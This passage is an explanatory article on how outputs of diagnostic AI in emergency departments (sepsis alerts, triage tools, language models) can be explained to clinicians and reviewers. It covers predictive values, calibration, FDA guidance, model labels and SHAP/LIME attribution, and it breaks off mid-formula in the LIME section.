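# Explaining the outputs of diagnostic AI in emergency care: contents, limits and accountability

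## Diagnostic AI in the emergency department and who needs its outputs explained

Diagnostic AI in emergency care is software that uses patient data to estimate what is wrong with a patient or how urgently they need treatment. It includes alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), programs that mark suspected fractures on X-rays, and language models that read the notes and propose diagnoses. Most of these systems are built with machine learning. Developers fit a model to many past cases instead of writing its rules by hand, and the fitted model often contains far more numbers than a person could follow. When a system marks a patient as high risk, the doctor who has to act on that result will want to know why, and so will anyone who examines the case later. An explanation of an output is an account of why the system gave this result for this patient.

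### Where the systems sit in an emergency visit

A visit begins at triage, where a nurse asks what brought the patient in, measures vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and temperature, and assigns an urgency level that determines how long the patient waits. A doctor then takes a history, examines the patient and orders blood tests, scans or an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity). As results come back, the doctor revises the differential diagnosis, the working list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The visit ends with discharge or admission to a ward or intensive care unit.

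Risk scores can be used throughout this process. They use data already in the patient's record (age, vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses) to produce a number, such as the probability of sepsis, or a category of urgency. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Emergency Medicine* (Amiot and Potier, 2025) describes departments that have tried models that monitor vital signs and blood results for early sepsis. These showed promise in getting antibiotics to patients sooner, though results varied between populations. Taylor and colleagues evaluated a triage support tool in live use. According to the summary in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026), nurses who had the tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

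Classifiers for scans and heart tracings are used once somebody has ordered the test. They take in the image or the recorded voltages and return a label or a probability for a fairly narrow question, such as whether there is a fracture, whether there is bleeding in the head, or whether the tracing shows a heart attack.

Language models take in text, such as the triage note, the doctor's history and the written report of a scan, and produce text that lists possible diagnoses, suggests a next test and usually gives some reasons. Because the wording varies from one run to the next, their answers are harder to score than a probability. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that instead assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories, for use in the symptom-checking applications that people use before they reach a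 hospital. The best of them agreed with an existing triage algorithm in only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases, but the models did better at the simpler job of recognising emergencies early.

Some systems combine different kinds of AI. In *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis*, Furlan (2026) used language models to enrich the data on 266 patients who had fainted. Decision trees, whose branches a physician can follow, then distinguished cardiovascular causes of fainting from other causes.

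### What an alert is worth

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through an emergency department and 50 have sepsis. A system calculates a risk score for every patient and raises an alert whenever the score reaches a set threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system leaves alone, 855 of 950, or 90%. Both figures sound respectable. A doctor looking at an alert needs a different one, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right: 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false alerts outnumber the true ones because a tenth of a large group is bigger than four fifths of a small one. In general,

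PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If the same system ran on 1,000 patients of whom only 10 had sepsis, it would raise 107 alerts and 8 of them would be right, about 7%. So a supplier's sensitivity and specificity do not tell a clinician what an alert means in her own department until she also knows how common sepsis is there.

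Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. A hospital might raise it until sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity rose to 96%. That would leave 68 alerts, 44% of them right, and 20 missed patients instead of 10. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless interruption, and somebody has to decide that before any patient arrives. That decision still partly explains why a particular patient did or did not set off an alert.

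A score is calibrated if, among patients given an estimate of 30%, about 30 in every 100 turn out to have the condition. A system can rank patients correctly without being calibrated. If every score and the threshold were halved, the system would raise the same 135 alerts, but a clinician who read the scores as probabilities would be wrong by a factor of two. The AUROC, a common summary measure, reflects only the ranking. It is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Bontrup's best model reached an AUROC of 0.87 for emergencies, but this does not show whether its probabilities were calibrated.

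The system raised no alert for the ten patients it missed, so there was nothing on the screen to explain. A review after harm may well begin with one of these patients.

### Explanation, description, readability and justification

"Explanation" can mean four different things. The differences are easiest to see with one imaginary patient, a 72-year-old woman with a cough whose sepsis score has just crossed the threshold.

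Explaining the output means identifying what pushed her score above the threshold, perhaps a fast breathing rate together with a raised lactate (a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen). Another patient with the same score could need a quite different explanation.

A description of the system covers which hospitals' records the developers used, exactly what the model predicts, how it performed in testing and where the threshold is set. Making this description available is usually called transparency. The description is the same for every patient, so a hospital can have all of it and still be unable to explain why a particular patient scored high.

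A readable model is one whose calculation a person can follow. *Explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (Okada, 2023) gives the example of a small decision tree for survival after cardiac arrest. For a 40-year-old whose heart was first found in ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm that a shock can sometimes correct), the reader follows the branches to a 30% chance of survival. If a model is too complex to follow this way, a separate method has to compute a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output. A readable model still needs a description of the population it was developed on, because a points score that a nurse can add up in her head may have come from a population nothing like her patients.

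The clinical decision has its own justification. The doctor gives the woman antibiotics now because pneumonia is likely, her blood pressure is falling, and an hour's delay would harm her more than an unnecessary dose. The score may be one of the reasons, but an accurate explanation of it cannot replace the others, because the score can be wrong even when the explanation of how the system produced it is accurate.

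The literature does not use these terms consistently. Okada uses "transparent" and "interpretable" almost interchangeably, and lists four purposes of explainable AI: justification, meaning the defence of the model's output, control, improvement and the discovery of new ideas. Amiot and Potier worry about an opaque system that ranks a patient as low priority "without clear justification". The missing justification could be an explanation of the score or the nurse's reason for accepting it, and a better explanation method could supply only the first.

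### Who asks, and how long they have

The treating clinician has seconds or minutes. Okada points out that during a resuscitation there may be no time to work out how a model behaves, so whatever is displayed must be understandable at once. It must also give clinicians the kind of information they need. Okada describes an interview study about a model that predicted deterioration in intensive care patients after bleeding around the brain. Its developers showed how much each input contributed to the prediction, assuming that clinicians needed to understand how the model operated. The clinicians found this of little help in understanding or trusting the model. They wanted to know whether the prediction made sense given the physiology and everything else they knew about the patient.

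An incident reviewer has weeks or months to work and can request records and technical help, but the evidence may be gone. The reviewer cannot recover the inputs, the model version or the screen as the clinician saw it unless someone stored them. Reviewers also ask about the absence of alerts as much as about alerts, and about how staff could reasonably have interpreted either.

Patients and families ask for explanations at the bedside, while there is still a choice to make, or much later, when something has gone wrong. They mostly want a justification, such as why this treatment was chosen or why they had to wait. Okada notes that clinicians already have to explain conditions and treatment plans in words patients can use, and the AI's contribution now becomes part of that conversation.

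Regulators consider a product over the longest period, from before it goes on sale through its later updates. They rely mainly on descriptions of the system and evidence of its performance across many patients. Amiot and Potier contrast the European Union's structured, risk-based rules with the more flexible American approach, which is designed to accommodate continual model updates. The law's disclosure requirements for each party are a separate matter from the information each would find useful.

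### Trust can be wrong in both directions

Trust, here the willingness to act on an output without checking it independently, can be too high as well as too low, though much writing on the subject treats low trust as the problem and explanation as the cure. In the sepsis example, a doctor who treats all 135 alerts as sepsis is wrong 95 times. Dismissing them all would be right those 95 times and would feel like good judgement on most shifts, but the doctor would ignore 40 septic patients. Someone who takes the absence of an alert as an all-clear will miss ten more. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

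Some evidence hints at too little reliance on AI. Okada cites a randomised trial of a system that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The trial showed no benefit, and its researchers guessed afterwards that some dispatchers may have distrusted an output that came without a reasonable explanation. Disuse may also have nothing to do with distrust. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's short blog summary, describes a prospective trial in which tired doctors stopped opening an accurate tool. The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it does not flag, without adequate checking. An explanation that makes all 135 alerts look more convincing would reduce distrust but worsen automation bias.

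### A language model on real emergency records

How far clinicians should rely on language models depends partly on how good the models' answers are, and there is now evidence on this from real emergency patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) compared a model with two physicians on 76 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

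*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, describes the method. Over two weeks, the team randomly selected patients whom the hospital had admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. For triage, the model received the patient's sex, age, complaint, means of arrival, urgency level and first vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. For the two later stages it received the doctors' notes, and at the end of the emergency visit it also received laboratory results and written imaging reports. The physicians worked from the same text. The model and each physician listed up to five diagnoses, and two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, scored them against the final diagnosis. A list counted as a success if it contained the exact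 diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model's total was 51 patients, against 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

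Both physicians were internists. The newsletter youcanknowthings, in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, objected that emergency physicians have far more practice at forming a list from very little information, which is what the triage comparison measured. This seems right, and it weakens any claim about emergency doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* goes further and calls such comparisons scientifically invalid, arguing that text-only tests handicap physicians. That is too strong for this study, because giving a second opinion from the chart is a real task, though a narrow one. The model received only text, with no access to the patient, scans or heart tracings. At the later stages the text also included the treating doctors' own reasoning, so some of the rise in accuracy may come from diagnoses already in the notes.

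The sample left out everyone who went home, and a success rate for lists of five gives neither specificity nor a count of false alarms. Both gaps matter for safety. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study included no analysis of where or for whom the model failed. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because decisions in the department often concern urgency, admission and immediate treatment more than the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that he sees such a model as "a second set of eyes".

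The model in the emergency experiment was OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024; the paper's other experiments used an earlier preview version. Models have improved considerably since then. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of them assigned to argue against the favoured diagnosis. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that it was about 83% accurate on 304 difficult published cases, against about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up. These were simulated work-ups under controlled conditions, not emergency patients, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Progress is also uneven across tasks. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail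 and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 29 standard cases and found that differential diagnosis was consistently the weakest part. The Boston percentages should therefore be read as a dated result for one model, and probably a low estimate of what newer models would score on the same lists.

The Boston emergency test did not examine the model's reasons, because the team cut every response down to a ranked list of disease names to hide which responses came from a machine. In a separate experiment on 20 teaching cases, physicians graded written reasoning, and o1-preview earned full marks on 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians. The grading scale measures how well a clinician documents reasoning, so it cannot show whether the text is faithful, meaning whether it reports what determined the answer.

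## What an explanation must contain for a clinician or reviewer to judge the output

Judging an output mostly means looking for ways it could be wrong, so an item is worth including in an explanation if it lets the reader catch a particular error. Several useful items describe the system rather than explain the individual output, because nobody can judge a risk estimate without knowing what it estimates and for which patients.

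### An alert at 02:10

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department shortly after midnight, weak and a little confused. At 00:50 a nurse records a low blood pressure. The doctor sends blood to the laboratory, which records a raised lactate at 01:20. At 02:10 a sepsis alert appears on the doctor's screen with an estimated risk of 40%. The system's alert threshold is 30%.

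The doctor has to decide whether to believe the alert. If the woman comes to harm, a reviewer will want to know why it came 50 minutes after the lactate result and 80 minutes after the low blood pressure. "Sepsis risk 40%" is compatible with several explanations. The software may recalculate only once an hour, which would be a design choice. The laboratory may have filed the lactate result on time, but a faulty connection delivered it late. Or the software could have had both values by 01:20, with the score staying under 30% until a faster breathing rate at 02:05 pushed it over, in which case the model worked as its developers built it.

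### The contents, and the error each one exposes

The reader first needs to know the intended use and population, including what outcome the 40% refers to, over what period, and in which kind of patient. Without this, people use a score to answer the wrong question. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe a near miss. A team had built a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital, and meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. At a planning meeting, somebody asked whether it could also help choose patients for intensive care. This raised the same concern as a Microsoft Research model that had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using that low risk to decide who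 needed intensive care would have denied these patients the treatment that produced it. A one-page fact sheet for a mortality model, in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, therefore carries a warning not to use the score to prioritise intensive care admissions or to limit care.

The explanation should give the times for each input. A blood result has at least three: when staff drew the sample, when the laboratory filed the result and when the software received it. If the woman has had a litre of fluid since 00:50 and her blood pressure has recovered, a score that still uses the 00:50 reading reflects her condition over an hour ago. Listing the inputs also helps the doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice. He was already worried by the blood pressure and the lactate, so if the 40% score rests mainly on those two values, it adds little to what he knew and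 is not an independent second opinion. It adds more if it draws on something he had not seen, such as an infection last month.

An explanation needs to mark missing, stale and odd values because software rarely stops when it lacks a measurement. It may carry the last value forward or substitute a typical one. If nobody has taken the woman's temperature since triage and the software reuses that reading, a reader who sees only the score may assume her current temperature is normal when nobody has measured it. Odd values can make a patient look sicker than she is. For example, a blood sample that stands too long before analysis can show a raised lactate when the patient's own level is normal. A short note beside the score, such as "no temperature since triage", lets the doctor see the gap and take the temperature again.

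The score should appear as a number next to its threshold. "High risk" could mean 31% or 90%. The reader also needs to know whether the score is calibrated in this hospital. Suppose the developers fitted the model in hospitals where 10% of patients had sepsis, and the figure here is 5%. If septic patients look the same in both places, and so do the others, the hospital can correct the score using odds (a probability divided by one minus that probability):

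corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of sepsis here ÷ odds of sepsis where the model was built)

= (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × [(0.05 ÷ 0.95) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90)] ≈ 0.32

Odds of 0.32 correspond to a probability of 24%, which is still far above the average patient's risk but below the 30% threshold. If the hospital chose that threshold because it wanted to interrupt doctors only for risks at least that high, this alert should not have fired. A hospital can check this more directly by counting how many of last year's patients with scores near 40% turned out to have sepsis.

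The explanation must also show what drove the score, which software usually works out afterwards by a separate calculation. This lets the doctor catch a score that rests on a measurement with an unrelated cause. The woman may have had a seizure, which raises lactate, or may take heart medicines that keep her blood pressure low, and the model may have no record of either. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) quote an emergency physician on this limit: "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." They interviewed 20 doctors and nurses, seven from the emergency department, who had worked with a live sepsis alert called TREWS for at least six months. Its alert page listed the measurements in the model and put a star beside the most important. Even so, some users thought that the system checked each measurement against a fixed limit,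 as their older alert had done. A doctor who believed this would read a star beside the blood pressure as "too low", when it means only that the value moved the estimate a good deal.

Which inputs would change the score is a related but separate question. If a normal lactate would have kept the woman's score under 30%, the alert depends on one blood test, and repeating that test is a sensible next step. If no single value would have made the difference, a repeat lactate cannot settle much. The calculation shows how the software responds to different inputs, and the doctor should not read it as advice on treatment. Paracetamol, for example, would lower a fever and might lower the score, but the infection would continue.

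An explanation should report how the system performs in patients similar to the one being assessed, because an overall average may not apply to that patient. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS had a sensitivity of 82% across five hospitals, and that 38% of the alerts clinicians evaluated were confirmed cases of sepsis. Neither figure shows how well it performs in women over 70 whose blood pressure is already low. Figures for such narrow groups are less certain because they rest on few patients. If a system detected sepsis in 9 of 12 such women who had it, its sensitivity in the group would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 95%. The explanation should therefore always give the count with the percentage.

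Last, the reader needs the model version and the threshold in force at the time, because suppliers update models and hospitals change thresholds. A doctor who relies on a published trial may be using a later version than the one tested. A reviewer who enters the woman's data into today's software might get 25% and wrongly conclude that the alert was a malfunction.

### Seconds for the doctor, weeks for the reviewer

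No doctor can read all this at 02:10. Staff can learn much of it beforehand, because the tool's intended use and test results are the same for every patient. The screen can then focus on the details particular to this woman and the warnings that apply to her.

| Item | On the screen at 02:10 | For the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and population | A warning only if she falls outside it | Full statement of use and the hospital's reasons for adopting the system |
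| Inputs and times | Blood pressure at 00:50, lactate at 01:20 | Every input, with the times of measurement, filing and receipt by the software |
| Missing, stale or odd values | "No temperature since triage" | Each substituted value and the rule that produced it |
| Score, threshold and calibration | 40%, alert at 30%, and how often patients here with this score have sepsis | Every score since she arrived, including those under 30%, and the local calibration results |
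| What drove the score | The two or three largest influences | The full list and the method of calculation |
| What would change it | A note if one doubtful value decides the matter | Results of rerunning the model with altered inputs |
| Performance in similar patients | A warning if tests showed worse results in her group | Results by group, with the number of patients |
| Model version | A small label | Exact model and settings, and a copy of the screen |

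The scores under 30%, which the doctor never saw, matter most for explaining the delay. If the software calculated 28% at 01:25 with the lactate among its inputs, the model's score was below the threshold. If it calculated nothing between 01:20 and 02:10, the reviewer should check the scoring schedule. Those scores can be retrieved only if the technical partners (the supplier, the hospital's data team and the others who run the system) chose to log them.

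The division in the table fits how clinicians used TREWS. They had too many competing demands on their time to explore the measures of each input's importance. Henry and colleagues found that much of their trust in the system came from outside the moment of the alert, through training, colleagues and published studies. This supports moving general information off the alert screen. Clinicians still need the patient's own details, because no training session can cover facts such as this woman's missing temperature.

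### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether a health professional can review the basis of a recommendation also helps determine which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about a patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must include letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

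The agency explains how it reads these criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January. Guidance of this kind is not binding, and developers may find other ways to satisfy the statute. For the criterion on independent review, the agency recommends four things:

1. The software or its labelling states the product's purpose, its intended users and its intended patients.
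2. The software or its labelling identifies the medical information the product needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
3. The software or its labelling describes in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general method, the data (so that professionals can compare it with their own patients) and the results of clinical studies.
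4. The output gives relevant information about the individual patient and flags what is known and unknown, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The FDA's recommendations overlap heavily with the contents set out for the 02:10 alert, but they omit calibration, the alert threshold and the model version. They cover what drove the score as part of the patient-specific information, because the FDA believes professionals understand a recommendation better when they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient. The FDA also asks developers to put the details most relevant to the decision first, to avoid information overload.

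One of the agency's hypothetical examples shows how much disclosure it expects. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the labelling states the program's purpose, users and patients. Despite the size of its training set, the program still fails because the professional cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

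The FDA treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, however much its maker discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, because people cannot adequately consider other information. The agency's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and raises an alert. Sometimes enforcement depends only on the time frame of the prediction. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

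The woman's sepsis alert is therefore a device, and a better explanation could not change that. Programs that read scans or heart tracings are also devices, however good the explanation, because they analyse images or signals. So for most of the diagnostic AI in an emergency department, suppliers cannot use explanation to avoid American regulation. Devices can still be sold under the FDA's oversight, and their safety then depends less on the doctor's own check at the bedside. But the four recommendations describe how software can stay outside device regulation, and the guidance does not cover the other requirements that devices must meet. The FDA's disclosure list is therefore not aimed at the alerts that doctors have the least time to question.

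Programs that suggest diagnoses are harder to classify. The agency says it would not regulate software that draws up a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review and finalise. A language model that reads emergency notes can fit that description. But when the patient has crushing chest pain, the same list supports an urgent decision. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has still not defined when a decision counts as time-critical, and that the guidance does not address AI.

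Cooley, another law firm, questions the agency's reasoning in a note to clients, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. It notes that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the agency's only cited support for automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The citation is weak, but the argument that clinicians lack time does not depend on it, and the TREWS interviews support that argument. A better objection is that some decisions are more urgent than others. Clinicians entered an evaluation of 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour and of 73% within three hours. Those figures do not show how long anyone spent thinking, but some sepsis alerts plainly leave time to check when a lactate was taken, unlike a resuscitation.

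### The one-page label

The near miss over intensive care led to the "Model Facts" label, a single page for clinicians modelled on food and drug labels. Sendak and colleagues give it sections for the model's name, location and version, a summary, the mechanism of the risk calculation, validation and performance, uses and directions, and warnings. Their example label, for a sepsis model, has unusually concrete warnings. Under these, clinicians should use the model only in settings where somebody has evaluated it, should not use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis or in intensive care without further evaluation, and should not let it assign treatment automatically.

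The label covers much of what the FDA recommends about purpose, development and validation, and it adds the version and warnings. Each hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with local results, much as hospitals track which antibiotics work against their own bacteria. The label also goes beyond the AUROC, which Sendak and colleagues say gives no actionable guidance to someone receiving an alert because it ignores prevalence and calibration. But the label is the same for every patient. The doctor at 02:10 could use it to confirm that the system was meant for emergency patients, but not to find out that this patient's temperature was missing.

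Its designers presented the label as a draft that needed rigorous testing. They left open where it should appear and how to handle alerts sent by text message, when the recipient may not realise that a model produced them. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that Duke University's innovation institute, where they worked, makes such labels for its own machine-learning projects. A European interview study, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, notes that model cards, a similar kind of summary, are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers.

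### What clinicians and patients ask for

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed three formats, including Model Facts, to eight hospital clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Participants preferred the first page of Model Facts. They noted that the number of patients behind the model and the inclusion and exclusion criteria were missing, and wanted both in order to judge whether the patient in front of them belonged to the population. One clinician said that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 is still poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity does not suit the question. Participants wanted a summary at first glance, with more detail on demand. They disagreed about pop-up warnings, which some expected colleagues to ignore. None of the clinicians worked in emergency medicine.

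The TREWS users were less interested in explanations of single alerts and did not think that understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. One emergency physician instead wanted to know which population the developers had used and whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. These users worked at one hospital where staff had taken to the system unusually well, and other research suggests the opposite. Ten studies in the systematic review *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI* reported concern that staff did not understand AI applications, including their outputs or the reasons for them.

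In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) asked 15 hospital clinicians about a hypothetical sepsis alert. The clinicians wanted trends in vital signs and blood results, a numerical risk of a named outcome such as septic shock within 24 hours, the variables behind the prediction and a clear next step. Trends are worth adding to the contents above, since a lactate that has doubled in an hour means something different from one that has been stable all night. But requests made in an interview about a hypothetical system are weak evidence of what clinicians will use on a shift. The TREWS page already offered something like the list of variables, and busy clinicians had little time to explore it.

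Patients' views come mostly from outside emergency care. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers about tools that infer mental states from phones and wearable sensors. The researchers identified five criteria for trust: agreement with what people already believed or had heard from trusted sources, rigorous training and validation, explainability, the ability to handle complicated illness, and a role that supports clinicians without replacing them. Participants asked for explanations that show the inputs and the cut-offs. One clinician asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" Some adolescents wanted a doctor to go through the reasons with them, which a list of variables on a screen would not provide.

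Agreement came up more often than explainability. Of the 80, 22 spoke of agreement with other trusted sources and 17 of agreement with their own beliefs and experience, while 11 raised clear criteria and seven raised the visibility of inputs. These counts show how many people mentioned each theme, so they are only a rough measure of its importance. Rai and colleagues nevertheless treat the appeal of agreement as a warning, because output that fits what a clinician knows is more plausible but also invites confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks. A doctor who suspects sepsis at 02:10 will find 40% convincing, and one who blames the woman's blood pressure tablets will find it easy to dismiss. Either could reconsider if the screen showed a missing temperature, an unexpected driver of the estimate or the tool's poor record in patients like her.

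## How risk scores are explained by dividing the score among the inputs

When a model is too complex to follow, software can still estimate how much each input contributed to a patient's score, which is called feature attribution. For the woman whose sepsis alert appeared at 02:10 with a risk of 40%, the result might read "lactate +19, blood pressure +16". This is the most common approach in research on clinical software. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations with clinicians and other users. Over 80% used methods that work on any finished model, such as SHAP for patient records or heat maps for images.

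The shares assigned to inputs such as lactate come from a calculation with several adjustable parts. The same score can therefore yield quite different shares, even though they look like measurements.

### Shapley values for one patient

Suppose, for simplicity, that the model uses only lactate and blood pressure. The software first calculates what the score would be with just one of these inputs. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with other patients' values. To get the score for lactate alone, it combines the woman's lactate with the blood pressure of each patient in a comparison group and averages the resulting scores.

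Suppose the comparison group is everyone who came to the emergency department last year. The average score is 5% using neither of the woman's own values, 15% using only her lactate, and 12% using only her blood pressure. Using both gives her actual score of 40%, so there are 35 percentage points to divide between the two inputs.

Adding lactate and blood pressure raises the score from 5% to 40%, and the software divides those 35 points between the two values. Lactate's share depends on the order in which the software adds them. If lactate goes in first, the score rises from 5% to 15%, which is 10 points. If it goes in second, the score rises from 12% to 40%, which is 28 points. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the software gives lactate the average, 19 points. Blood pressure adds 7 points if it goes in first and 25 if it goes in second, so it gets 16, which brings the total to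 35.

This rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players who had cooperated. For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that does not contain *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in that group, and v(S) is the average score when the model has the patient's own values for the inputs in S and borrowed values for the rest. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half, which gives the plain average used above.

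Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They proved that only one way of dividing a score into additive shares meets three conditions. The shares and the average score must add up to the patient's score. An absent input must get a share of zero. If developers change the model so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its share must not fall.

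The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to made-up weights. But it applies only after somebody has defined v by deciding how to fill the gaps and which patients' data to use. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in their survey of the mathematics, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that this is often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

An exact calculation also becomes slow as inputs are added. The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each one, so a model with 22 inputs has more than four million groups, and the software has to average over the comparison group for each. In practice, the software often either uses a random sample of the groups of inputs, as in KernelSHAP, or a shortcut for a particular type of model. For a simple weighted sum of unrelated inputs, the shortcut calculates each input's share by multiplying its weight by the difference between the patient's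 value and the comparison group's average.

A doctor can easily misread the averaged share. Without the lactate result, the woman's risk would be 12%, not the 21% that "Lactate +19" seems to imply, because this model responds mostly to the combination of the two values. On their own they add 10 and 7 points, and having both adds another 18, which SHAP splits evenly between them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes separating an input's standalone effect from its interactions. Here, that would show the doctor that neither value alone brings the score near the 30% threshold, which is arguably more useful at the bedside than the shares of 19 and 16.

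### Compared with whom?

The woman's doctor may object that he never thought of her as an average visitor to the department. She was weak and confused, and he already suspected an infection. So suppose the software compares her only with patients who have a suspected infection.

| | All emergency patients | Patients with suspected infection |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of her values | 5% | 20% |
| Her lactate only | 15% | 28% |
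| Her blood pressure only | 12% | 26% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Share of lactate | 19 points | 11 points |
| Share of blood pressure | 16 points | 9 points |
| Total to divide | 35 points | 20 points |

Lactate now adds 8 points if it is counted first and 14 if it is counted second, for an average of 11. Blood pressure adds 6 or 12, for an average of 9. The patient, the model and the score are the same as before, and both sets of shares are correct. The first set accounts for how she differs from everyone who came to the emergency department, including people with sprained ankles, and the second for how she differs from other patients a doctor would already be worried about.

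In an extreme case, an important input can have a share of zero. This would happen to lactate if every patient in the comparison group had the same lactate level as she does, because adding her value would not change the score. The model would still use lactate just as it did before.

Sarpong and Commey express the choice as the question "Compared to what?" and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. In a hospital, the comparison is with a group of patients, and a display that gives the shares without naming that group is incomplete. A line such as "Risk 40%, against 5% for all emergency patients" takes up little room on a screen. A triage nurse and a doctor who has already examined the patient might reasonably want different comparison groups, but each should know which one the software used.

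### Fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is slightly older than SHAP and starts from the idea that a short formula might approximate a complex model well enough for patients very similar to the one being assessed, even though no such formula can reproduce the model for every patient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method with the example of a flu prediction, in which LIME listed sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

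For the woman with the sepsis alert, the software would make several thousand altered copies of her record, with the lactate, blood pressure and other values changed at random. It would run the model on each copy and give more weight to the copies closest to her real record. Then it would fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to the model's scores. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Written out, the software looks for the simple formula g that makes

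Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

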